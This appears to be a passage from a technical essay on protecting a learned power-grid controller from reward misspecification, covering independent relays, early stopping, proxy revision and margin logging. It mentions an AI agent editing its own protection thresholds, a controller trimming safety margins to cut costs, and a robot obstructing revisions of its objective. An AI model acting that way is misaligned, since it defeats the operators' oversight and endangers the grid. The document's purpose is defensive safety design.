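The reward in this experiment discouraged overloads and collapse and encouraged survival. It gave no credit for cheaper power, so the controller had little incentive to run lines close to the shield's threshold. With a score like J, the busiest lines would probably operate at the 98% threshold.

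### Protection outside the controller

A shield relies on a simulator, often the same one that the controller trained on. If the simulator's rating for a line is too high, the controller will overload the line and the shield will allow it. A protective relay measures the current itself and opens the circuit when the current exceeds a fixed setting, whatever the simulator predicts.

This second layer is valuable to the extent that it fails independently of the controller. Suppose a controller lets a line exceed its limit once in ten years, and the relay fails to act one time in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, the line goes unprotected once in 10,000 years. But if one in ten of the controller's errors comes from a faulty sensor that the relay also uses, the line goes unprotected about once in 100 years. A more reliable relay would barely change that figure, but giving the relay its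 own sensor would restore most of the protection.

The protection must be separate from the controller in its software, power supply and authority, as well as its sensors. In a hypothetical example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent defeats its protection by editing the thresholds, and a controller could do the same to a relay that accepts settings from it. Staff should be able to change the settings only through a process that excludes the controller.

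Good protection can also encourage the behaviour it guards against. If the relay always trips before an overload damages the line, the accounts record no damage costs, and a controller scored on cost will risk overloads more often. Suppose overloads rise from one every ten years to one a month. With the same independent relay, the line would go unprotected during an overload once in 83 years instead of once in 10,000.

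Relays also protect individual equipment rather than the grid as a whole. When a relay opens a circuit, the power flow moves to neighbouring circuits, as it did at Ernestinovo. An operator who treats the relay setting as the operating limit has no margin left for the failures that follow a trip. Each relay trip should therefore count as a controller failure, even when nobody loses power.

### Stopping optimisation early

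In the content example, optimisation helped at first and did harm later, so one safeguard is to stop optimising before the harm begins. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Every possible policy is then a point in a shape with flat sides, a reward is a direction, and the best policy for that reward is the point furthest in that direction.

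Suppose the designers believe that the directions of the proxy and the true reward differ by an angle of at most θ. A step in training is certain to help if it points within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction, because it then points at least slightly towards every true reward they consider possible. Training first heads straight along the proxy. When it reaches a side of the shape, it has to slide along it, much as dispatch slides along a line limit, and each new side turns it further away. The rule is to stop once

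proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × (the gain from moving straight along the proxy)

If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when its gains fall to half the initial rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial tasks with pairs of rewards they generated. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation grew stronger. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it often stops too soon because it guards against the worst possible true reward within the angle. On average, it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the task. It lost less when the two rewards were close.

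If the real angle is larger than the designers believe, the rule may do no better than unrestrained optimisation. On a grid, experts could estimate the angle by comparing a sample of dispatches, but the estimate would cover only harms they can recognise. Laidlaw and colleagues' later method, which penalises the controller for straying from past practice, restrains it more gently. Designers using this method must make a similar judgement about how well the proxy correlates with the true reward.

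Maier and colleagues argue for a principled limit on optimising general-purpose AI, either by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's size. They add that a trained model never fully satisfies its objective, even when the objective is right, because its data, capacity and training time are finite. For a grid, this means a perfect score would not guarantee that the trained controller kept its margins.

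It is hard to know where to set the limit. If nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, as Pan and colleagues argue, nobody can tell whether a given limit lies safely before it. In four of their experiments, a cap on network size would have prevented a sudden loss of true reward, but they found the critical sizes only by training networks beyond them. Passing the breaking point does little harm in a simulator. For a grid controller, limiting the actions is probably more practical than limiting the training, since engineers know what a 50 MW redispatch does but have no similar sense of what a million-parameter network will do.

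### Limiting impact and revising the metric

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two further remedies, using the model in which a proxy omits some of the attributes that people care about. The first forbids the robot from changing any attribute the proxy omits, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. The second lets people replace the proxy at regular intervals.

In the invented content example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. Requiring the robot to leave diversity and well-being at 7 prevents all harm, but it also prevents any improvement because the robot has no spare budget.

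To revise the proxy, people choose the attributes that yield the most utility for the resources they use in the current state. At first these are revenue and engagement, because both are scarce. The robot might raise them entirely at the expense of diversity. When all three reach about 4.1, total utility is 19.4, and further improvement is no longer guaranteed because diversity now matters as much as the other two. If the designer left the robot running on the old proxy, total utility would later fall.

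Combining the remedies works better. In each round, people choose the most and least valuable attributes as the proxy and hold the rest fixed. In the first round, the robot trades diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which brings the total to 18. In the second, it does the same with well-being and engagement, which brings the total to 20, the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their model's assumptions, this procedure converges to the optimum in general.

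Those assumptions are demanding, because people have to see the whole state, including the attributes that the proxy omits, and know how much each is worth at the margin. For revision alone, the robot must also not waste resources. If it might, the safest policy is to switch it off at once, because it could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. The robot must not obstruct the revisions either.

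Margins also have to change slowly enough for people to keep up. The controller that trims the town's margin by 0.1 MW at a time would use it all up between one daily review and the next. Operators can deal with this by limiting how much any margin may change between reviews. They can limit only the margins they measure, but they don't need to know what each one is worth.

### What to log

Revision depends on somebody noticing that the margins have changed, which a mean often doesn't show. The table gives invented figures for a grid of 100 lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, before and after an operator installs a new controller.

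| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 40 MW | 41 MW |
| Margin exceeded by 95% of lines | 22 MW | 8 MW |
| Smallest margin | 15 MW | 2 MW |
| Lines with less than 10 MW | 0 | 6 |

The mean margin has improved slightly, but the weakest points have almost no protection left. The smallest margin is the clearest warning sign, but a single faulty sensor can distort it, so the log should also record the rest of the distribution and name the lines with the smallest margins. Weather may explain why those lines change from day to day, but seeing the same six every day suggests that the controller is reducing their margins to save money.

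Each entry should record the smallest margin during the interval and the margin that would remain after the worst single failure. Voltage and stability margins need their own columns because they can shrink while thermal margins grow. Operators should compare days with similar demand and weather, or a mild spring will hide shrinking margins. A slow rise in line loading over several years would be the warning sign from the OPA model.

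The log should also count relay operations, blocked actions and penalties incurred. It should record every change to a weight, limit or relay setting, and who approved it, so that a lowered penalty weight appears beside the loss of margin that followed. The controller should not be able to write to the log, which needs its own sensors where the operator can afford them. If the designers later add the smallest margin to J, the log will have to track whatever the new score leaves out, such as the number of lines with margins just above the minimum.
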